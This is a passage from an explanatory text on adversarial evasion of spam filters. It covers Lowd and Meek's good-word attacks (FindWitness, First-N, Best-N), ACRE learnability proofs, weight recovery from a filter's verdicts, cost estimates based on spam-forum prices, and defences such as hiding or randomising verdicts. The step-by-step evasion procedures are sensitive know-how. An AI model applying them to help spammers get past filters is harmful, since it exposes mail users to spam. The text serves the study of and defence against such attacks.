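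The attack also wastes most of its queries. At the 0.04% success rate of Graham-Cumming's random words, 10,000 queries produce about four successes. The spammer learns from each of the other 9,996 only that a random collection of words was not good enough, which was likely anyway. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.005 bits if one of them comes up 0.04% of the time. All 10,000 verdicts together would therefore carry about as much information as 51 verdicts with equally likely outcomes. Even after a success, the spammer doesn't know which of the added words got the message past the filter.

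Lowd and Meek made the same criticism, that an attacker learns very little from a message the filter always blocks. They solved this by finding a message so close to the threshold that adding one good word could change the verdict.

### Finding a message close to the threshold

The procedure for this, FindWitness, needs one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it lets through. It starts with the legitimate message and removes the words that are not in the spam, one at a time. Then it adds the spam's words, also one at a time, and stops as soon as the filter blocks the result. It has to stop eventually because the changes would otherwise make the message identical to the spam.

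Suppose the attacker faces the eight-word example filter, which blocks a message when its odds of being spam exceed 9. The legitimate message is "meeting attached thanks" and the spam is "refinance cheap click". The attacker can change the words in any order, and one possible run goes as follows:

| Query | Message | Odds of spam | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attached thanks | 1/20 | passed |
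| 2 | thanks | 1/4 | passed |
| 3 | (no words) | 1 | passed |
| 4 | cheap | 5 | passed |
| 5 | cheap click | 20 | blocked |

The attacker sees the filter's verdicts but not the odds it computes. The last two messages differ by one word and got opposite verdicts, so they are a witness pair. The filter's threshold must lie between their odds.

### Collecting the first good words

The First-N procedure adds one word from a dictionary to the blocked message of the pair. If the message now passes, the word must be good, because nothing else has changed. The program puts the word on its list, removes it from the message, and tries the next one. It stops when the list has n words.

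Added to "cheap click", the other six words of the example filter give these results:

| Added word | Odds of spam | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1 | passed |
| attached | 4 | passed |
| thanks | 5 | passed |
| regards | 13.3 | blocked |
| offer | 40 | blocked |
| refinance | 400 | blocked |

First-N finds "meeting", "attached" and "thanks" but misses "regards", a weaker good word that the spammer loses little without. Adding "regards" cuts the odds that the message is spam by only a third, and the message needs them cut by more than half to get past the filter.

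First-N misses more words the further the blocked message is above the threshold. If FindWitness had added "refinance" after "cheap", the blocked message would have had odds of 100, and only "meeting" would have gotten it through. Lowd and Meek point out that the two messages in a witness pair might even differ by the heaviest word in the filter, and then few or no other words could reverse the verdict. They say this is rare in practice, especially when the filter has many features. When it does happen, the attacker can start again from two other messages or use a larger dictionary.

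### Ranking the words by strength

First-N lists the first good words it finds, and some of them may be much weaker than others. The filter's verdict doesn't reveal a word's weight, but the Best-N procedure lets the attacker compare good words by making the message harder to get through.

It begins by running the First-N test on the entire dictionary. It also collects bad words by adding each dictionary word to the message that barely passed, "cheap", and noting which ones get it blocked. In the example, these are "offer" (odds 10), "click" (20) and "refinance" (100). Then it adds one of the bad words to the blocked message and tests all the good words again. With "offer" added, "cheap click offer" has odds of 40:

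| Added word | Odds of spam | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | 2 | passed |
| attached | 8 | passed |
| thanks | 10 | blocked |

So "meeting" and "attached" must be stronger than "thanks". An attacker who wants the two best words can stop here.

In a longer run, the program narrows the list of good words with one bad word after another. If enough good words pass to fill the remaining places among the best n, the program discards the ones that failed. If too few pass, they must all be among the best n, so the program accepts them and looks for the rest among the words that failed. It stops when it has n words. It also stops if ten bad words in a row change nothing, and then fills the remaining places with random words from those it has not ruled out.

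Lowd and Meek describe the test as a comparison between the good word and the bad word, but this is only approximately right. "Thanks" cuts the odds by a factor of 4 and "offer" only doubles them, yet the message was still blocked because its odds started at 20, above the threshold of 9. The good word has to outweigh the bad word and also make up the distance to the threshold, which matters less when the witness pair lies close to it.

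The ranking can also fail to identify the single best word, if that is all the attacker wants. When "offer" is added to the message, both "meeting" and "attached" can still get it through, but when "refinance" is added, neither can. To separate them, the attacker needs a bad word that multiplies the odds by something between 2.25 and 9. The example filter has two, "cheap" and "click", but both are already in the message, so the program would have to choose between "meeting" and "attached" at random. Even then, according to Lowd and Meek, Best-N never produces a less effective list than First-N.

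### Words and queries needed

Lowd and Meek ran both procedures 100 times on each of their Hotmail filters, with a dictionary of about 23,000 words. They measured success as they had for the passive attacks, by the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maxent: words | Maxent: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
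| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The query counts are averages, and First-N usually needed fewer queries. In more than 60% of the runs, it found 100 good words with under 1,000 queries. A minority of much longer runs must have raised the average. Those runs probably started from a blocked message that scored too far above the threshold for most good words to bring it below.

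In these simulations, the filter returned its true verdict on every query and its weights never changed. The results show how much a patient attacker can learn from a filter's verdicts. The Slashdot readers' objection still applies to a filter that learns during the attack, because First-N involves sending thousands of nearly identical messages.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to evade

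Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking and slightly more resistant to the best passive word list, but it did much worse against active attacks. Even First-N, which doesn't rank words, needed fewer words against maxent than Best-N needed against naive Bayes.

Best-N needed nine words against maxent and 29 against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the large weights that maxent gave some good words, which an active attacker can find but a passive attacker mostly misses. Each of the nine words provided about 11% of the required change in score, compared with about 3.4% for each of the 29.

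The designer of a maxent filter can make such strong words rarer. The program that fits the weights tries to maximize this quantity:

log probability of the correct labels − (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) / 2σ²

The second term penalises large weights. It comes from a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before training that the weights are scattered around zero with variance σ². A smaller variance makes the penalty heavier. Because the penalty squares each weight, it also favours spreading the evidence over several words. One weight of 3 adds 9 to the sum of squares, whereas three weights of 1 add only 3.

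Lowd and Meek set the variance to 0.1 because that worked best on the messages they held back for tuning. When they trained another filter with a variance of 0.01, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. That would mean 32 to 40 words instead of 20 for First-N, and about 14 to 18 instead of 9 for Best-N. The attacks also needed more queries, though never more than three times as many. The new filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. A smaller variance might help further, but Lowd and Meek warned that it would make the filter less accurate on mail that nobody had tampered with, so filtering would be worse even when nobody was attacking.

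### What the queries cost

Whether 60,000 queries are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, since that is one query for every hundred messages. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries might be too many.

Prices from the spam trade suggest that sending the queries costs very little. In 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied servers that controlled Cutwail, a network of infected computers that sent spam for paying customers. Their paper, *The Underground Economy of Spam*, also draws on a copy of a private forum for spammers, where the going rate was $100 to $500 per million messages. At that rate, the queries for a Best-N attack would cost $6 to $35, and those for First-N about $2 at most. By comparison, a mailing of 10 million messages would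 cost $1,000 to $5,000.

At the same prices, a personal filter is a poor target. Graham-Cumming's 10,000 test messages would have cost $1 to $5 to send, all to get spam into one inbox, whereas an ordinary spam message costs a small fraction of a cent.

Finding out whether a query got through the filter is harder than sending it. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that sending and checking queries may be more complicated than sending spam, but the spammer can test many words at once instead of waiting for each verdict. They also suggested running Best-N on only the words with the highest and lowest frequency ratios, the measure from their passive attack. This might miss a few of the best words but would skip most of the weak ones. If that still takes too many queries, a spammer can use First-N, which against naive Bayes adds 30 more words to each message but saves almost 59,000 queries.

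Whether a real message gets through also depends on more than its words. Mail servers accepted only about 30% of the messages that Cutwail tried to deliver. Invalid addresses caused most of the failures, but 16.9% occurred because the sending computer was on a blacklist. Almost half of the infected computers appeared on at least one blacklist within three hours of coming online. A spammer who tested words from such a computer could easily discard a good word, thinking the message had been blocked for its content when the server had blocked the computer.

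Cutwail's customers could test their messages for free on its control servers. Each server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, and customers could revise a message until it passed. Mail providers could not see these tests, but the results applied only to SpamAssassin. Providers with other filters were harder to reach. On the forum, addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half the normal price. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought this was probably because those services had more sophisticated filters.

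### Cutting off the feedback

Graham-Cumming argued in 2006 that active attacks are trivial to defeat, because a spammer who gets no feedback cannot carry them out. He noted that feedback leaks out when mail programs load web bugs and when mail servers send error messages or reports of failed delivery. In his 2004 talk on spam trends, he had already told buyers to ask whether a filter stops web bugs from working. Spammers were also using frames and silent background sounds to learn when somebody had opened a message. Filters therefore also had to clean up quarantined spam, so that a user who looked through it would not alert the sender.

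Software makers closed some of these channels. The version of Outlook Express in Windows XP Service Pack 2 stopped loading images in messages from people outside the user's address book, and Atwood welcomed the change for this reason. It would have stopped Graham-Cumming's experiment. But in the Cutwail data from 2010, 3.5% of mail servers still sent back a response saying that they had flagged a message's content as spam.

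If a filter doesn't tell senders when it blocks their messages, honest senders lose useful error messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed asking the sender to resend a blocked message, which would alert an honest sender but also tell a spammer whether each test message was blocked.

Even giving senders no feedback does not help when the attacker is also a recipient. Anyone can open an account with a public mail service, send messages to it, and see which ones land in the spam folder. The provider cannot hide the verdict from its own customer. Graham-Cumming's remedy therefore works best for a filter that serves one person or one company, and worst for large shared filters, where the attacker's gain far outweighs the effort of sending test messages.

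### Giving unreliable verdicts

If the provider cannot hide the verdicts, it could make some of them wrong on purpose. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of a filter that answers correctly with a probability of 0.8. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that inconsistent verdicts would defeat their procedures as written. A single wrong answer during FindWitness, for instance, could produce a false witness pair. But Lowd and Meek expected an attacker to get around this by sending each test several times.

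If errors are independent, an attacker who sends the 0.8 filter five copies of each test and accepts the majority result will be wrong 5.8% of the time. The error rate falls to 2.0% with nine copies and 0.4% with fifteen. Sending fifteen copies of every test would raise First-N's query count against naive Bayes from 3,083 to about 46,000, which is still fewer than Best-N needs without noise. Those queries would cost at most $23 at the forum's prices. The filter would misplace at least one in five of its users' legitimate messages.

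The provider could make the filter's deliberate errors repeatable, so that identical messages always get the same verdict. The attacker could get around this by putting a different neutral word in each copy. A legitimate message blocked by one of these errors would also stay blocked when its sender tried again.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose a standard for judging such trade-offs. They studied people who copy a classifier by training another one on its answers, and they argue that a defence is no better than a worse classifier if it reduces the owner's accuracy as much as the copier's. Their own defence distorts the probabilities that a classifier reports but never changes its top answer, so the owner loses no accuracy. They acknowledge that it does not hinder someone who copies only the top answers. It would not hinder First-N or Best-N either, because they use only the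 verdict.

Giving random verdicts only near the threshold causes fewer errors, because few ordinary messages fall there. Lowd and Meek objected that this still adds errors and might reveal to the attacker which messages are near the threshold. Suppose the example filter gives random verdicts whenever the odds are between 4.5 and 18. "Cheap click", at 20, is always blocked. Adding "meeting" or "attached" takes the odds below 4.5, so the message always passes. Adding "thanks" or "regards" gives mixed results. The attacker has found the two strongest words despite the noise, and the mixed results show which messages are close to the threshold, which FindWitness would otherwise have to search for.

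Later tests of this idea had mixed results, though they used other kinds of data and often involved attackers who wanted to copy a model. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a defence that reversed answers near the boundary with a probability of 0.48, which makes a single answer there almost useless. But *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that, in the experiments with this defence, an attacker who sent many queries could still reach an extraction rate of close to 90%. More favourably, *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that random noise in low-confidence answers protected neural networks against the best attacks then available. This evidence is weaker if those attacks, like First-N, assumed reliable answers and did not try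 to average out the noise.

Another approach is to randomize the filter. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) tested a spam classifier that switched at random between two sets of features. Under attack, it was 86.8% accurate, compared with 66.1% for a single fixed classifier. Using different features probably helps because a word that is good in one set may not count in the other. However, a spammer with enough queries could look for words that work in both.

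*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, gives a less favourable assessment of adding random noise to a classifier's weights. On some data, this lowered the evasion success rate only from 80% to 65%. The review's explanation is that a randomized classifier still has to be accurate to be useful, so most of the answers it gives an attacker are correct.

The review describes another defence, detecting the queries. An attacker who knows little about a classifier has to explore, and exploratory queries tend to look unusual. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a detector distinguished one kind of query attack from normal use with a score of at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, before the attacker had learned enough to evade the classifier. First-N should be fairly conspicuous too, since it sends thousands of messages that differ by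 only a word or two. In 2004, a Slashdot reader had suggested that company mail servers look for this pattern. The spammer could respond by spreading the queries over many accounts and sending them slowly, but each new account adds to the work of collecting the verdicts, which was already the most demanding part of the attack.

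## Recovering a filter's weights and the cheapest way past it

First-N and Best-N give a spammer a list of good words to add to any message. A spammer with one particular message to deliver has the narrower problem of finding the smallest change that gets it past the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many queries this takes and called the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). Dalvi and colleagues had already computed the best strategy for an attacker who knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek thought such complete knowledge was rarely realistic, so their attacker has to learn by experiment.

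### The cheapest message that passes

In ACRE, a message is a list of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. The classifier c assigns 1 to messages it blocks and 0 to messages it lets through. The attacker starts with one message of each kind and can then query the classifier with any message they construct to learn its verdict.

The attacker also has a base message, written xᵃ, which is the one that would sell best if there were no filter. Every change makes it worse, and a linear cost function adds up the damage:

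a(x) = a₁|x₁ − xᵃ₁| + a₂|x₂ − xᵃ₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xᵃₙ|

Each coefficient aᵢ is positive and gives the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would probably cost more than removing most other words. If every coefficient is 1, the cost function is uniform, and the cost of a message is the number of words the attacker has added or removed.

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message that gets through:

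MAC(c, a) = the minimum of a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

The base message "refinance cheap click" has spam odds of 400 under the eight-word example filter, and these have to fall to 9 or less. The strongest single changes are adding "meeting" and removing "refinance", and either one alone lowers the odds only to 20. Two changes are enough, so the MAC under a uniform cost is 2.

A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if one algorithm can always find a message of minimal cost with a polynomial number of queries. This number may grow as a fixed power, such as n² or n³, of the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages, but it may not double with every extra feature. If finding the exact minimum is too hard, the classifiers may still be ACRE k-learnable, which means that the algorithm always finds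 a message costing at most k times the MAC. The definition limits the number of queries but not the attacker's computing time.

### Evading a filter and copying it

Learning theory usually studies how to reproduce a classifier. In the standard "probably approximately correct" model, the learner has to agree with the classifier on most examples from some distribution. An ACRE attacker needs only one good message, so there is no distribution of examples, and success depends on how well that message suits the attacker. If all messages suit the attacker equally well, the attacker needs no queries, because the message already known to pass is as good as any other.

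Reproducing a filter exactly can be impractical even when evading it is easy. Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014), in *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries*, cite a proof by Abboud and colleagues that exactly learning a linear classifier with n yes-or-no features and weights of −1, 0 or 1 can take almost 2ⁿ queries. That is hardly better than testing every possible message, and for 1,000 words, 2ⁿ has 302 digits. Lowd and Meek's algorithm needs only a polynomial number of queries to find a message that gets past the same kind of filter with few changes.

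Some classifiers are not ACRE learnable. Suppose a filter lets through exactly two messages and blocks everything else. If the attacker starts with the less desirable of the two, they need either luck or an exponential number of queries to find the other.

Other classifiers are very easy to learn. Suppose a hand-written rule blocks every message that contains "refinance" but not "meeting". The attacker starts with a blocked message, such as "refinance cheap", and tests the effect of adding or removing each of the eight words in turn. Removing "refinance" gets the message through, and so does adding "meeting". The other six words make no difference, so eight queries reveal the whole rule.

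### Measuring the weights of continuous features

Linear filters are easiest to analyse when their features are continuous, meaning they can take any numerical value. Suppose a filter has two such features with weights 2 and −1, and blocks a message when 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds the threshold of 3. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the threshold, only that the filter blocks (3, 1) and lets (0, 1) through.

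The attacker first needs a witness pair, which FindWitness would normally supply. Here the two starting messages differ only in the first feature, so they already form one. The blocked message has the higher value of that feature, so the feature's weight must be positive.

The attacker can set this weight to 1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change how the filter classifies any email. The attacker still has to measure the second weight in the same unit.

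| Step | Message | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search between 0 and 3 on the first feature | (1.5, 1) | 2 | passed |
| | (2.25, 1) | 3.5 | blocked |
| | (1.875, 1) | 2.75 | passed |
| After more halving, very close to | (2, 1) | 3 | passed |
| Step back by 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | passed |
| Lower the second feature by 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | passed |
| By 2 | (1, −1) | 3 | passed |
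| By 4 | (1, −3) | 5 | blocked |

Each query in the first search halves the interval that contains the boundary, and nine queries reduce its length from 3 to less than 0.01. The boundary is at (2, 1). Stepping back to (1, 1) puts the message below the threshold by a known amount, the weight of one unit of the first feature.

The attacker then lowers the second feature in doubling steps until the filter blocks the message, and repeatedly halves the last interval to find where the verdict changes. The verdict changes once the feature has fallen by 2. That fall raises the score as much as a rise of 1 in the first feature, so the second feature's relative weight is −1/2. The attacker's weights, 1 and −1/2, are the true weights divided by 2.

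If there are more features, the attacker repeats the last search for each one. The search would never end for a feature with zero weight, so the algorithm first tests one very large change in each direction and sets the weight to zero if both get the same verdict. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratio between the weights. An attacker who knows how many digits the filter uses to store its numbers can recover the relative weights exactly.

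### Why changing one feature is enough

An attacker who knows the weights can get past the filter at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. This ratio is the reduction in score per unit of cost.

Suppose the base message is (3, 1), and its score of 5 has to fall by 2. If changing either feature by one unit costs 1, the attacker should lower the first feature by 1, which costs 1, rather than raise the second by 2, which costs 2. If changing the first feature costs 3 per unit instead, each unit of cost lowers the score by 2/3 through the first feature and by 1 through the second. It is then better to raise the second feature, which still costs 2. Using the first feature alone would cost 3, and getting half the reduction from each would cost 2.5.

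The same argument works for any number of features. If r is the highest ratio, no feature lowers the score by more than r per unit of cost. A message that is G above the threshold therefore costs at least G/r to disguise, and changing only the feature with that ratio costs exactly that much.

Because the algorithm measures weights only approximately, it may pick a feature whose ratio is slightly below the highest. Lowd and Meek proved that it can still get within any chosen margin of the minimum, so linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any positive ε.

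The result holds only if the attacker can change a feature as much as necessary, which is often impossible in email. The search above used a value of −3, but a word can't appear in a message a negative number of times. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters recorded only whether a word was present. A spammer who adds "meeting" once gets its full weight, but repeating it has no further effect, so the spammer then has to find another word.

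### Present or absent

With yes-or-no features, the attacker also can't measure weights by searching through intermediate values, because a word is either present or absent. It can even be hard to find out whether a given word ever affects the verdict.

A word affects the verdict only if it has a witness pair, meaning two messages that differ only in that word, one blocked and one passed. In the example filter, "cheap offer" has odds of 10 and is blocked, but adding "regards" lowers the odds to 6.7 and the message passes. The First-N attack missed "regards" because the odds of its test message were too far above the threshold. To find the pair, the attacker needed a combination of the other seven words with odds between 9 and 13.5. There are only 128 combinations to check, but each additional word in the filter doubles that number.

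Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a witness pair exists for a given word is NP-complete. This means that a proposed pair is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding one in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no efficient solution.

The proof uses one of these, the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 8, the corresponding filter has three words with those weights, a fourth word with a weight of 1/2, and a threshold of 8. The fourth word can change a verdict only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to more than 7.5 but no more than 8. Those weights are whole numbers, so their sum must be exactly 8. The words with weights 3 and 5 give that sum, so the fourth word has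 a witness pair. If the target and threshold were 7, no combination would work, and the fourth word would never change a verdict. Anyone with an efficient way to find witness pairs could therefore use it to solve any subset-sum problem.

This hardness concerns computing time and would remain even if the attacker knew all the filter's weights. It also applies to the worst case, so the problem may be much easier for a real filter. Adding or removing a word with no witness pair never changes a verdict, so the attacker can leave many weights unknown and still find a message that gets past the filter with small changes.

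### Undoing changes and trading two for one

For yes-or-no features with a uniform cost, Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the legitimate message and moves it towards the spam. It keeps track of the changes, meaning the words in which the current message differs from the base message, and tries to reduce their number in two ways:

1. It undoes each change in turn and keeps the result if the message still passes.
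2. It undoes two changes at once, makes one new change instead, and keeps the result if the message still passes.

The algorithm repeats both steps until neither helps.

Suppose the attacker wants to send "refinance cheap click" past the example filter and starts from "meeting attached thanks". The two messages differ in six words, so the initial cost is 6. If the attacker restores the words of the pitch first, the run goes like this:

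| Test | Odds of spam | Verdict | Changes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "refinance" | 1/20 | passed | 5 |
| Add "cheap" | 1/4 | passed | 4 |
| Add "click" | 1 | passed | 3 |
| Remove "meeting" | 20 | blocked, so put it back | 3 |
| Remove "attached" | 5 | passed | 2 |
| Remove "thanks" | 20 | blocked, so put it back | 2 |

The message is now "refinance cheap click meeting thanks", the full pitch with two added words. The second step tries to replace both added words with one of the three unused words, but even the best of these, "attached", would leave the odds at 80. The algorithm stops at two added words, the true minimum.

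The answer changes if the attacker removes the innocent words first. The message is then empty, with odds of 1. Adding "cheap" raises the odds to 5, after which adding either "refinance" or "click" would get the message blocked. The final message, "cheap", also counts as two changes because two words of the pitch are missing, but it is worthless as an advertisement. A uniform cost treats deleting the product and adding a stray word as equally bad. A linear cost with a high weight on deletions would express the spammer's preferences better, but Lowd and Meek proved their guarantee for yes-or-no features only under uniform costs.

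The second step changed nothing in this run, but it matters in others. Suppose the pitch is "refinance click", with odds of 80, and the attacker starts from "attached thanks". After adding both words of the pitch, the attacker can't remove "attached" or "thanks", because removing either one would raise the odds to 16 or 20. But replacing both with "meeting" gives odds of 4, so the message passes with one added word instead of two.

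### Why the result costs at most twice the minimum

The proof shows that if the algorithm had stopped at a message with more than twice the minimum number of changes, it could have continued.

Suppose the cheapest message has m changes that the other message lacks, and that together they must lower the score by at least R to get the message past the filter. The strongest of these changes then lowers the score by at least R/m.

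The algorithm's message has more than 2m other changes. None of them raises the score, because the first step would have undone any that did. The first step also couldn't remove any single change, so whichever one we leave out, the rest must lower the score by less than R in total. We can arrange 2m of the rest in m pairs, which together lower the score by less than R, so at least one pair lowers it by less than R/m.

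Replacing that pair with the strongest change from the lowest-cost message would lower the score further and use one fewer change. The second step tries every such replacement, so the algorithm would have made this one instead of stopping, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped. Linear classifiers with yes-or-no features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable under uniform costs.

The algorithm can still make more changes than necessary. Suppose a message gets through only if its odds of being spam fall by a factor of at least 64. Two words that each divide the odds by 8 would be enough, but the algorithm has found three words that each divide them by 4. Removing one leaves a factor of 16, and replacing two with one of the stronger words gives 4 × 8, or 32. Neither is enough, so the algorithm stops at three changes.

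### The experiment on the Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on the naive Bayes and maxent filters they had trained on Hotmail messages for their good-word study. Each run started from one legitimate message and one spam, and every word added or disguised counted as one change. They limited the attacker to one of three word lists, because they did not assume that the attacker knew all of the filters' nearly 290,000 features. The lists were a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and 1,000 random English words that the filter recognised. The attacker could change anything else in the bodies of the two messages only while searching for a first witness pair.

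The plain algorithm would have needed too many queries. With 23 changes left, trying all 23,000 dictionary words as replacements for each of the 253 pairs would take about 5.8 million queries. The researchers therefore had the program skip changes that had failed in earlier rounds and test far fewer pairs. If the changes are divided into pairs, at least one pair must be no stronger than average, so trying one such division is enough to preserve the guarantee. If the number of changes is odd, one is left over, and the program tries a second division that leaves out a different change.

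They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and word list and compared each result with the true minimum, which they could calculate from the filter's weights. "Times the minimum" is the cost of the message found divided by the MAC:

| Word list and filter | Changes: median | Changes: most | Times the minimum: median | Times the minimum: worst | Queries: median | Queries: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
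| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 1.5 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maxent | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 1.5 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 1.5 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maxent | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 1.5 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maxent | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 1.5 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

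In every row, the attacker made at most 17% more changes than the minimum for at least half of the messages. The worst result was 1.5 times the minimum, well below the guaranteed limit of 2. A ratio of 1.5 means, for example, making three changes when two would have been enough.

Maxent was again easier to evade than naive Bayes because its weights were larger. The attacker needed fewer changes and so had fewer pairs to test.

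The shorter word lists worked almost as well as the dictionary. With 1,000 random words, the median number of changes rose from 23 to 31 against naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 against maxent, but the attacker needed less than a tenth of the queries. Random words had backfired in the passive attack, but in this attack the attacker could test them and use only the good ones.

These figures leave out the runs that failed. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maxent runs, the attacker never found a witness pair. Changing the words in the body was not enough to reverse the verdict, because other features, such as those from the headers, had too much influence. Lowd and Meek thought an attacker could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Maxent took less effort to evade than naive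 Bayes when the attack worked, but the attack failed more often against it.

On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek concluded that the algorithms were practical, partly because an attacker can send many queries at the same time. With the same dictionary, the new algorithm used a median of 261,000 queries to disguise one message, while Best-N used about 62,000 against naive Bayes to find a list of words that could disguise any number of messages. Sending the new algorithm's queries would cost between $26 and $131 at the 2010 forum prices. A spammer sending one advertisement to millions of people could afford that, but one who changes the advertisement often would do better with Best-N. Lowd and Meek said that they had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and that a spammer who knew the domain could manage with far fewer queries.

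### Does the attacker know the features?

The theory assumes that the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can change each one separately. Lowd and Meek called this an idealization and relaxed it in their experiment by limiting the attacker to easily guessed words. The results with 1,000 random words suggest that an attacker doesn't need to know most of the features of a filter that counts single words.

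Changing features separately is a bigger problem. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) notes that editing a spam message to have a desired set of features is straightforward in simple cases but difficult when the features are sequences of words. Inserting "meeting" between "cheap" and "loans" removes the sequence "cheap loans" and creates "cheap meeting" and "meeting loans". The attacker can't change one of these three features without the others, so a change in the verdict no longer shows which feature was responsible. CRM114, the filter that caught all of Wittel and Wu's padded messages, uses such sequences.

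The attacker must also be free to send any number of queries. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) make the same assumption in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, which extends the theory beyond linear filters. They admit that it may not hold in practice, but defend it as a way to study the strongest possible attacker. They also point out that queries built around the message the attacker wants to send make the attacker's intentions easy to guess.

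The algorithm for yes-or-no features is especially conspicuous because the filter blocks nearly all of its queries. Each query that passes reduces the number of differences by one, so if a search starts with 500 differences, at most 500 queries can pass. If the search takes 261,000 queries, the filter must block more than 99% of them. In many security systems, a blocked query can lead to rate limits, a ban or a human investigation. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes newer attacks that reduce the number of blocked queries to a few hundred and argues that even this is plenty to alert defenders.

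### Are the answers honest?

A single wrong verdict can affect the rest of the search. If the filter mistakenly lets a message through, the algorithm accepts the change and builds on a message the filter would normally block. If the filter mistakenly blocks a message with a useful change, the version with a memory may never try that change again. Lowd and Meek left open the question of when ACRE learning could handle noisy classifiers. The usual remedy is to repeat each query, but that would multiply an already high query count.

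Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a filter that switches at random between several classifiers. They began with a single classifier and showed that if the defender can learn it efficiently from labelled messages, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy by using the filter's verdicts as labels. This does not contradict the proof about 2ⁿ queries, because a close copy may still be wrong about rare messages. That limitation also makes the result less useful to a spammer, because the copy only has to be accurate on messages like those the attacker collected, and a sales pitch padded with unrelated words may be very different from them.

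With two classifiers, the attacker's copy can't be perfect. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of messages and the filter uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's lowest possible error is

Δ × the smaller of p and 1 − p

If a filter chooses at random between two classifiers, using each half the time, and they disagree on 10% of messages, an attacker's copy will mispredict the filter's decision at least 5% of the time. The defender can increase this error by choosing classifiers that disagree more, but if they disagree often, at least one of them must often misclassify messages.

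Vorobeychik and Li tested this on the Enron email data by training two classifiers on separate halves of the features. Switching between them made copying much less accurate when the defender had little training data. With more data, the two classifiers became more alike and the advantage faded. A large mail provider has plenty of data, so it would probably gain little. In their models, the defender should always switch at random against highly targeted attacks, but should usually use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate ones, which bulk spam more closely resembles.

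### Does the filter stay the same?

Lowd and Meek's theory also assumes that the filter doesn't change during or after the search. They ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would still help tomorrow, especially against a spam filter that is often retrained.

Their algorithm makes this problem worse because it removes every change the message doesn't need to pass the filter, so the final message may only just pass. "Refinance cheap click meeting thanks" got through the example filter with odds of 5. If retraining weakened "thanks" so that it halved the odds instead of dividing them by 4, the odds would rise to 10 and the filter would block the message. The spammer could prepare for this by also adding "attached", which would bring the odds down from 10 to 2. That would mean adding three words instead of two, so a spammer who expects the filter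 to change has to exceed the minimal adversarial cost.

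## Evading a filter without recovering its weights

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features measures every weight and then works out the smallest change that gets a message past the filter. This only works on a linear filter, because a filter with a curved boundary has no single set of weights to measure. In Nelson and colleagues' method, the attacker searches directly for a message that passes with little change, without measuring the weights. This works on a much larger family of filters.

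### Convex regions

If each message is a point whose coordinates are its feature values, a filter divides the space of messages into a blocked region and an allowed region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc. A crescent isn't convex because the line between its tips crosses the gap. Nelson and colleagues call a classifier convex-inducing if at least one of its two regions is convex.

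Every linear filter qualifies, since both sides of a flat boundary are convex. Anomaly detectors also qualify if they allow only what falls inside a sphere, or if they fit a bell curve to normal data and flag anything too improbable. In both cases, the allowed region is the convex one. A filter that blocks a message only when several linear filters all classify it as spam has a convex blocked region instead.

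### Searching in several directions at once

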